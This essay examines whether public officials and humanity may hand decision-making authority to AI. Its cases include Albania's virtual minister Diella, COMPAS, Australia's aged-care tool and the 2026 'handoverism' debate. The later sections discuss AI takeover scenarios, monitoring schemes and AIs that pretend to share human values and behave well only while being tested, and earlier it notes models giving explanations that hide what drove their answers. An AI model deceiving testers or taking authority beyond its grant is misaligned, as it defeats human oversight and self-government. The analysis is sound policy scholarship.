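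| Hobbes | Counts only if people's conduct clearly shows that they mean to submit | Justified, but may be too weak to keep the peace | Justified where peace requires it |
| Mill | Shows only what people chose each time | Justified | Not justified, because it ends the liberty that made the choice worth respecting |
| Self-binding | Not an act of self-binding | Justified, but no protection against a lapse of judgment | Justified only for a limited time and purpose |

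Continued use is therefore a weak basis for lasting authority, even for Hobbes, who was the most willing to let people give up their power permanently. An explicit grant is acceptable on every view as long as voters can actually end it. In the permit city, this means voters must decide on the whole plan while the city still has examiners who can train new ones.

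## May public officials let an AI make their decisions?

The residents of the permit city were deciding how to run their own government, but a minister, judge or benefits officer uses power that belongs to other people, who granted it to a particular office for a purpose. So even if she has excellent reasons to trust an AI, she may have no right to let it decide for her.

### Albania's virtual minister

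In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar that was supposed to make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's web portal. A week after the presentation, the avatar appeared on a screen in parliament and said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

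Diella, Albania's virtual minister, never held a minister's formal authority. The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry (quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*). Diella doesn't seem to have had authority in practice either. Five months after the decree, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions.

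Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, the opposition argued that an algorithm can't take responsibility for its choices. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, on grounds of jurisdiction and standing, without approving the appointment. In its announcement, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that using a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

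The court published its full reasons in November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's view that Diella is a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented because they thought the provisions were unconstitutional.

The ruling protects officials' formal authority, but real authority could still shift to the AI. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of its new purchasing system, Rama expects Diella to oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while people keep making the decisions. An official who received bids already ranked by Diella would be in much the same position as the hospital committee.

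### A second opinion and a sentencing score

Sweden's prime minister in 2025, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked chatbots for "a second opinion", as Thanh Danh (2025) reports in *AI in government?*. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT", according to a Guardian story excerpted in Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*.

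Swedes hadn't voted for Kristersson's human advisers either. If he used the chatbots as he described, he kept both formal and real authority. But the public can't check how he used them, because the conversations were private.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the software's maker kept its method secret.

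In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's software-generated risk scores. The judge had explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning about the software's limits, including its secret method and concerns that it rated too many minority defendants as high risk.

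These limits keep formal authority with the judge, but they are less effective at ensuring that he really makes the decision, because he may not know how much a machine has influenced him. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared were similarly unaware. A written warning about the software may help a little, but a warning wasn't enough for the students in Skitka's study.

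### Aged care in Australia

The clearest transfer of authority among these cases is to software much simpler than a current AI advisor. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is an algorithm that classifies how much government-funded home support an older person needs and how urgently. A human assessor collects the information, but since November 1, 2025, assessors haven't been able to override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the point of the assessors was.

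| Case | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Diella | Human officials, with Rama responsible for the system | Human officials, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Kristersson's chatbots | The prime minister | Probably the prime minister |
| COMPAS in *Loomis* | The judge | Mostly the judge, with an unknown influence from the score |
| Australian aged care | The government | The tool and whoever sets its rules, unless a review changes the result |

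Diella attracted far more attention than the Australian tool, but a grand title is a poor guide to how much control an AI has. The Australian tool determined what help people received, even though it had no avatar or cabinet seat.

### Limits on passing power on

Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power. The people gave it power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", and they agreed to obey laws made by those they had chosen. A parliament that gave an AI's output the force of law would break this rule. A legislator who always votes as an AI recommends doesn't formally break it, since parliament still passes the laws. But Locke's reason applies to her too, because her voters are getting the judgment of something they didn't choose.

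Locke's rule is less relevant to officials who apply the law. He let the executive act at its own discretion for the public good, and he didn't discuss what advice it could use.

American courts let Congress delegate a good deal of power. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about import duties, the Supreme Court required only that Congress give whoever uses the power an "intelligible principle" to follow. The court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. A law that told an agency to let an AI set import duties, without giving any principle for setting them, might fail the test. But the test concerns the instructions Congress gives, so a clear statute would probably pass even if the official applying it always followed an AI.

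*Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) supports this reading. The challengers objected that a private company's projections helped determine a charge on phone companies. Under the commission's rules, those projections count as approved if the commission takes no action for 14 days, which resembles the "acts unless vetoed" rung of the ladder. The US Supreme Court held that the company only advised, because the commission kept the power to decide. The court was satisfied with formal control, whereas the EU's highest court looked at who had real authority in the SCHUFA case.

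English common law comes closest to addressing the official who always agrees with an AI. If a statute gives her discretion, she has to use it, and she may not "fetter" it with a rule she never reconsiders or let someone else decide for her. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission, saying his policy was to do so unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

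The same reasoning applies if an AI takes the agriculture minister's place. An official whose policy is to refuse every application that the AI refuses has given away a decision the statute assigned to her. However, she may follow the AI as a general policy if she listens to people who say their case is different. *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971) allowed a ministry to have a general policy of refusing grants for items costing less than 25 pounds. The company had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders costing about 20 pounds each, and it lost because the ministry had been willing to consider its argument.

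The rule against fettering discretion may be hard to enforce against an official who simply approves every recommendation. The housing minister had put his policy in writing, but this official may leave no evidence that she has stopped thinking. The rule also doesn't apply where the legislature has removed the discretion, as with an Australian assessor who can't override the tool.

An AI might instead count as part of the minister's staff. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, since no minister could make thousands of decisions personally. The minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Rama's responsibility for Diella follows a similar pattern. But a minister can ask a civil servant why she refused an application, and discipline her if the answer is bad. To answer for an AI in the same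 way, the minister would need to be able to find out why it produced a result, and to change or withdraw it.

### Knowing better and being in charge

These legal rules mostly govern who may hold a power. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund asked whether superior knowledge could justify holding one. He accepted that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them, but he denied that this gives those people a right to rule. He argued that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

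Citizens could reasonably suspect an AI of having biases that outweigh its knowledge, even if nobody could say what the biases were. They could suspect the same of university graduates if a country gave graduates extra votes, even though graduates may know more about economics. An AI's developers chose its training data and decided which answers to reward, and a test of its knowledge won't necessarily show how those choices affected its judgment about taxes or policing.

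An official might reply that the AI has no authority over her, and that she is using the authority voters gave her to follow good advice. This is a fair defense of Kristersson if he weighed what the chatbots told him, but it gets weaker the less an official weighs the advice. Voters accept that the candidate they choose will consult others, but they hardly accept that she will stop using her own judgment.

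Estlund's objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. Reasonable people could accept a computer's calculation of how much tax someone owes under settled rules, since they can check it. They have much less reason to accept its answer on whether the rich should pay more.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher developed a related worry about "algocracy", a system in which algorithms organize and constrain decisions that affect people. His argument assumes that a legitimate public decision needs both a good result and a process that people can understand and take part in. If algorithms produce better results by methods that people can't follow, public decisions may lose legitimacy even as they become more accurate.

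Danaher considered whether to resist such systems or accommodate them. Resisting them means giving up benefits, possibly including saved lives. Accommodating them could mean having people review the algorithms, enhancing human abilities or giving citizens their own technology for watching the government. He doubted that any of these would fully solve the problem. Human review, for instance, gets harder as the systems get more complex.

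Government decisions were hard to understand even before AI. A benefits applicant can't read an official's mind, and the official may not know what influenced her. A computer system is easier to examine in one way, because a tester can run the same application 10,000 times, changing one fact each time, while a human official would get tired and start to remember the case. But the tester needs access to the system, which Loomis couldn't get for COMPAS.

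In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy*, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022) use a theory on which an official's decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' aims, it rests on reasons that fit those aims, and those reasons are accessible to the public. A machine-learning system looks for statistical patterns and may find that people with a certain combination of address and job history often miss payments, but that correlation isn't the kind of reason a legislature had in mind when it told officials to help people in need.

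Current language models can write reasons in plain English, but those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models' answers shifted toward A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Officials also make up justifications after deciding, but a court can still ask whether the stated reason is true and whether the law allows it. An agency could hold an AI to that standard by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the decision changes. Beckman and colleagues accept that surrounding institutions can supply reasons and make them accessible, and they consider some uses of machine learning more worrying than others.

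Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that officials owe an explanation to the public as well as to the person affected. Citizens together authorize public power, so they need to know whether officials are using it properly. A letter telling a man that he scored too low for home help may let him correct a wrong answer on his form, but the public wouldn't learn from it how often the system is wrong or who chose its weights.

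### Who controls the system

An AI could make good decisions and give good reasons for them, and still leave people in someone's power. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argued that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. His rough test was whether people who lose out from a decision can regard it as tough luck, and not as the work of someone's will that they can't control.

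Software without a will of its own may not be able to dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, so an AI official could be an improvement on a human one. A clerk who can refuse a permit until the applicant pays a bribe has the sort of power Pettit objected to. A program that applies the same rules to everybody would take this power from her, which is something like what Rama promised.

But the power may just move to the people who run the program. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders, and the investigation was still open in August 2026. The case still shows why replacing the clerk isn't enough, because someone who could secretly change how a system ranks bids would have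 power over every tender at once.

Contractors' incentives raise a similar problem. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is testing an AI-driven system for approving certain treatments in advance, and the companies that run it earn a share of the spending they prevent. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, argue that the records, obtained by a digital rights group, show the need for stronger legal limits. Clinicians must confirm refusals, but a patient might still reasonably suspect that a refusal reflects the company's financial interest and not just bad luck.

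### The case for competent decisions

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan imagines jurors who convict a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, or because they dislike him. Nobody would tell the defendant to accept the verdict just because the jury had followed the proper procedure. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes decisions by incompetent decision-makers, including voters. He thinks a society should consider giving more political power to better-informed citizens if that produces better results.

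The argument for letting an AI decide is strongest where the facts are clear and mistakes do serious harm. Suppose an office decides 10,000 disability claims a year, and its officials get 1,200 wrong while an AI would get 400 wrong. Keeping the officials in charge means 800 more mistakes every year. A person who can't pay her rent because of one of those mistakes could fairly ask why her neighbors' interest in having human officials should count for more than her claim.

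Giving authority to an AI also avoids one objection to Brennan's proposal of extra votes for educated citizens, which is that it would rank some adults above others as political judges. However, it could give unusual influence to the few people who develop the AI.

But Brennan himself says that his principle rules out incompetent decision-makers without giving every competent one a right to decide. The principle also applies to AI systems, so an agency would have to show that its system is competent at the decisions it will make, including those about unusual applicants. An AI that judges disability claims well may have no special competence to decide how much a country should spend on disability rather than schools.

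Choosing the more accurate system also doesn't require giving up the right to challenge its decisions. If appeals corrected half the mistakes in either case, 600 would remain with the officials and 200 with the AI, so the AI with appeals would be the best of the four arrangements. Brennan cares about results, so he too has reason to want people to be able to appeal decisions, provided that appeals fix more mistakes than they introduce.

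### Terms for a legitimate delegation

A legislature could therefore let an AI make some public decisions without abandoning its responsibilities, but it would have to set terms, starting with which decisions the AI may make. A law might let a system decide whether a building permit application meets the fire code while leaving exemptions to people. This follows the reasoning behind the intelligible-principle test, and it limits the system to decisions on which someone has tested it. A vague grant to "improve planning" would let the system choose the goals of planning.

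Applicants would also need reasons they can contest. The notice should identify the facts and rules that determined the result, and someone with the power to change that result should hear objections. For the wider public, the agency could publish error rates and let independent researchers test the system. If a company knew exactly how a system scored bids, it could write its bid to suit the formula, so an agency might have to give some details only to auditors.

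A named person has to answer for the arrangement as a whole. This should be someone who can change the system or stop using it, such as a minister or the head of an agency, rather than the junior official who signs each result. That person doesn't have to defend every result as correct, but should have to explain what still justifies the system's powers.

The grant should also expire unless the legislature renews it. Supporters would then have to make their case again, when there is more evidence, whereas a grant with no end date stays in place until opponents have enough political support to repeal it. Legislatures often renew expiring laws with little debate, so the renewal vote would work better if a new independent evaluation had to come first.

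None of this helps much if nobody can do the work without the system. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called human involvement "untenable" because the department had lost resources. An agency in that position keeps the legal right to switch off its AI but may be unable to do so in practice. It could keep some staff deciding a random share of cases unaided. Those decisions might be worse for the people concerned, so the agency should draw them from cases in which mistakes are easy to correct.

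### The Australian tool on these terms

Australia's aged-care tool meets some of these conditions and fails others:

| Condition | How the tool does |
|---|---|
| Stated scope | Met. It classifies need and priority for home support. |
| Reasons people can contest | Partly met. People can ask for a review, but critics describe the tool as a black box. |
| Someone who answers for it | Partly met. A minister answers questions in parliament, but the assessor who meets the applicant can't change the result. |
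| Expiry unless renewed | Apparently not met. |
| Capacity to decide without it | Probably met for now, since experienced assessors still see applicants. |

A tool with a clear scope can still work badly. According to Aged Care Guide, the Senate heard evidence that nobody had trialed the algorithm before its introduction. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the algorithm combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95 percent of the time, for example, and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57 percent of cases. Many such errors wouldn't change a person's final classification, but only a trial could show how many would. On Brennan's principle, the government should have run one before it relied on the tool.

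Of the 541 review requests reported by Aged Care Guide, people withdrew 215 and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers decided the remaining 224 on the merits, affirming 92 decisions and varying or setting aside 132, or 59 percent. This isn't the tool's overall error rate, because people with bad results are more likely to ask for a review, and reviewers may have had new information. But an older person who needs help must now go through a review to get a correction that the assessor in her living room might have made.

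The government also removed the override without much publicity. The Senate heard that it decided to do so before its 2024–25 budget. According to HelloCare (2026), an Australian aged-care news site, assessors had been told they could use clinical judgment, and the government then removed the override without public consultation or an announcement. For Pettit, the government's ability to do this would matter even if the tool's results were good.

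A member of parliament has since asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The name recalls Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated income estimates to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, has also begun an inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes an investigation into the use of the tool, but HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers the complaints and not the tool itself.

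Opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool. The government could fairly object that assessors differ, so two people with the same needs might get different amounts of help, and that overrides can spoil good results as well as correct bad ones. Restoring the override also wouldn't set an end date for the tool or reveal how it weighs people's answers. But if assessors had to record a reason for each override, independent experts could examine a sample of overridden cases and a sample of those left unchanged. The government would then learn whether its assessors improve on the tool, which it can't find out while they have no power to override it.

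## Should humanity hand authority to superintelligent AI on purpose?

Australia's aged-care tool decides one kind of question, and parliament could take that power back. In late 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should deliberately let superintelligent AI direct society as a whole, without either limit. Critics called support for this idea "handoverism".

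### How the dispute unfolded

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* (2026). In the central passage, which Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good for them, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

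On October 22, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, attacked this way of thinking in a lecture. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the AI industry quietly expects machines to take over running companies and governments. Ball said people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. On November 18, OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were Ball's own.

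Ball argued that believers in the consensus overestimate how fast AI displaces people. If someone with that view had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is evidence against rapid mass replacement, but employment is a poor measure of drift, since every member of the hospital committee kept their seat. Ball also conceded that he could be wrong, and said that many of liberalism's basic principles may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors.

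Teslo's November 11 essay opens with a remark by someone building AI at a large lab, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found such views common and objected that nobody had explained what democracy would mean in such a world or when most of humanity would consent to it.

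Two weeks later the dispute reached Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news outlet Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so the report can't show how many employees hold this view. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

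- In 2024, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.
- Later that year, he suggested that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to human scientists.
- In February 2026, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI.

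Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. An Axios spokesperson stood by the report.

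Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about governance. The three men say they want much the same thing.

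### Can a task turn into government?

Some readers doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) disagreed, finding the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz found one 2023 Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box" to be the closest thing to contrary evidence, but it probably never went through full corporate approval.

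Most of the remarks Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction. Someone can want AI to drive cars without wanting it to set the speed limit. The remark about the economy fits less well, because deciding what to reward in people is a large part of what governments do. But Amodei described it as one possible future, which isn't the same as recommending it.

The line between doing tasks and governing is also less clear than his examples suggest. The hospital's advisor had to weigh patients' competing needs just to rank equipment requests, and an AI that did this for enough hospitals would be setting health policy. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Mills's report. He argues that people already let AI make some decisions whenever they use a coding agent, so the question of whether to hand over "some decision-making power" is too vague to divide people into opposing sides.

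### From a few rules to the whole world

Proposals for handover differ greatly in how much the AI would decide. In the most modest, an AI would enforce a short list of rules, such as a ban on building pandemic viruses, and leave everything else to people. Alexander's essay describes several versions. Teslo thinks Alexander favors the fifth, titled "God", in which people would ask the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

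*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers an intermediate form of handing over authority. It defines deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. This covers less than all of politics, but whoever controls those decisions would influence nearly everything else.

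*Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a kind of handoff in which nobody loses any formal power. One example is a programmer who gives an AI a high-level goal and accepts whatever it suggests unless the suggestion is obviously insane. In the essay's fictional 2028, an army of superintelligences must obey a human oversight committee, but in practice makes nearly all the most important decisions. A government could therefore deliberately hand real authority to AI without amending its constitution.

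The most detailed proposal combines handover with a long delay. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a widely read scenario of AI disaster in 2025, calls for postponing superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group reasons that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

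In a discussion of the scenario, *ai 2040 plan a*, one of its writers says that by the epilogue, people should in practice mostly be handing off to the AIs, so the delay doesn't end in permanent human rule. The writer thinks the AIs might by then be philosophically competent enough to solve almost all the remaining problems.

| Form | What the AI decides | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of a few rules | Whether someone is breaking them | Every other decision |
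| Deference on AI risk | How to build later AI systems and manage major risks | Ordinary politics, at least at first |
| Rule behind a human committee | Nearly everything important | The formal right to refuse |
| AI 2040 | Most hard questions, after a slowdown | About ten more years to prepare |
| "God" | How to arrange the world | Whatever the AI leaves them |

Even the guardian would need a great deal of power. To stop every country from building a virus, it would have to watch every laboratory and be able to overpower any army that protected one. People would then depend on it to keep interpreting its short list narrowly.

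Some people hope that humanity could take control back later. A comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that keeping human institutions is necessary for this but probably not enough, because they could weaken from disuse. A parliament that had met for 30 years only to approve an AI's laws would still have a building, members and voting rules, but none of its members would ever have written a law.

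### The argument in five premises

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it looks roughly like this:

- A superintelligent AI would make better decisions than people do, judged by people's own standards.
- People could verify this before giving it power.
- Government is a service, so it doesn't matter who provides it.
- Refusing would cost lives that the AI could save.
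- No alternative is stable, because people who keep control will lose it anyway.

The first four are reasons to want a handover, and the fifth is a reason to accept one even without wanting it. The lab employee in Teslo's essay relied on the fifth as a premise.

#### Whose standards?

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, disputes the idea that there is a single set of human standards to serve. Zhou sees every person and every group as a coalition of competing wills. No arrangement can satisfy all of them, so a permanent peace would leave some of them losing forever, and they would be right to reject it.

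A standard puzzle from voting theory shows why superior intelligence might not help. Suppose people disagree about what society should put first:

| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Growth | Tradition | Equality |
| One third | Tradition | Equality | Growth |
| One third | Equality | Growth | Tradition |

If the AI puts growth first, two-thirds of people would prefer equality. If it switches to equality, two-thirds would prefer tradition, and if it switches to tradition, two-thirds would prefer growth. The AI can't fix this by reasoning better, because the group has no stable preference for it to discover.

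Supporters can reply that human governments face the same problem, and that an AI might find compromises nobody else would think of or let different communities live by different priorities. But a party that loses an election can try again in a few years, while the losers under a permanent handover would have to persuade the AI. The objection is therefore strongest against the "God" version and weakest against a guardian that leaves such questions to politics.

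#### Passing the test before taking power

Alexander's argument applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how they ever could be. It is already hard for people to evaluate an AI whose judgment is better than their own when it only gives advice. Evaluating one that would rule is harder still, because people would have to do all their testing while they could still switch it off, when an AI with bad aims would have the most reason to behave well.

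Suppose people think there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI is only pretending to share their values. If each test exposes half of all pretenders, independently of the other tests, passing ten tests reduces that chance to about one in 9,000. But if the AI can recognize tests and behave perfectly during them, passing them leaves the chance at one in ten.

Redwood Research suggests deferring to AI that is only slightly more capable than it must be to take over safety research and strategy. Such systems should be easier to test than a superintelligence, and they could help check their successors. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a flaw in the first system could pass to all its successors. The AI 2040 writer also concedes that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult, and regrets not thinking about it more carefully.

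#### Government as a service

Few people care who repairs the road as long as somebody does it well. If government is a similar service, people who want safe streets and good hospitals have no reason to insist that humans provide it. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a national election, so she might give up very little influence in exchange for much better government.

But customers trust a service partly because they can change suppliers. Voters can together dismiss a government, which gives it a reason to keep serving them. A superintelligence with permanent control would have no competitor. It also wouldn't need people's work or taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues argued about economies and states, so only its own values would keep it attentive to people. The comparison with a service therefore supports a contract that people can cancel more than it does a handover.

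Other critics reject the comparison altogether. Amodei wrote that people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security and, according to Castro, compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. Zhou wrote, "I do not consent." A supporter could cite Hume's argument that few governments rest on consent, but that is a reason to give people more say in government rather than less.

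#### The cost of refusing

Mills describes a moral argument, made by Amodei and others, that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control starts to look irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people would have good reason to drive less if statistics showed the cars were safer.

The car example fits Amodei's distinction, though, and that distinction weakens the moral case for handing over authority. An AI can design a cancer drug while an elected government decides who pays for it. Most of the lives at stake may depend on tasks like this, so people could save them without giving up control over society. Supporters could reply that governments also cause deaths, by delaying treatments or starting wars, and that only an AI with real authority could stop them.

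If the lives really do depend on a handover, their number still has to be compared with the risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.3 billion. Suppose that an AI in charge could prevent every one of those deaths, but that a failed handover would kill everyone. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, and it would save more than that if it reduced the chance of failure by more than

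$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{8.3 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. If they are right, removing less than a tenth of that risk would be enough to justify a year's delay for research. This calculation counts only people alive now and treats losing control as harmless unless people die. Counting future generations or the value of self-government would favor a longer delay. The calculation also assumes that everybody waits. If one country delays and another doesn't, people bear the harm of waiting and still face the risk.

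#### Does anyone have a better plan?

Redwood Research argues that as AI improves, refusing to defer to it becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible, and that people will eventually be unable to control the most capable systems. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion but dislikes it, arguing that the suggested alternatives are either worse than handing authority to AI or too unstable to last. AI companies know that this handover is deeply unwanted, but they have no better solution and hope that wiser AI systems will help them find one.

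Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who thinks people should keep control. In Barak's plan, trustworthy AI systems would monitor others and stay ahead of any dangerous ones, so that none became powerful enough to threaten the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's account but points out that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

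Supporters of handover can fairly ask critics for a plan, and "human control" isn't one until somebody explains who will control what. But the lack of a plan is a weak argument for handover in particular. Mowshowitz considers every alternative that he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Supporters consider that unrealistic because companies and countries are racing one another. If so, they need to explain how rivals who can't agree to stop could agree on which AI should rule and what it should value.

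The belief that handover is inevitable may also help bring it about. Engineers who think nothing can stop superintelligence have less reason to refuse to build it, and politicians who think so have less reason to regulate it. Teslo told a reporter that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

### What the polls asked

Few polls have asked directly about handing authority to superintelligent AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies' building superintelligent AI.

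Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, discusses a survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research and concludes that Americans don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, mentions a poll in which a large majority would reject a carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI making nearly all the decisions. If the poll used the word "pets", the wording may have led more people to reject the idea.

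The polls make it hard to claim that the American public has asked for a handover. They don't show what people would choose if refusing meant more deaths from cancer, or if the AI ruled for a trial period of five years. A handover would also affect billions of people outside the United States.

### Limits, a yardstick and a compact

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that both men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. At least in words, they prefer the one alternative that Mowshowitz considers better than handover.

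Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each successive word in a passage of $N$ words the probability $p_i$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Labs already calculate perplexity, and it has tended to fall as models become more capable.

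Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at carrying out a plan without improving its ability to predict text, which is what perplexity measures. A lab could therefore stay under the limit while its models kept gaining the abilities that worry people.

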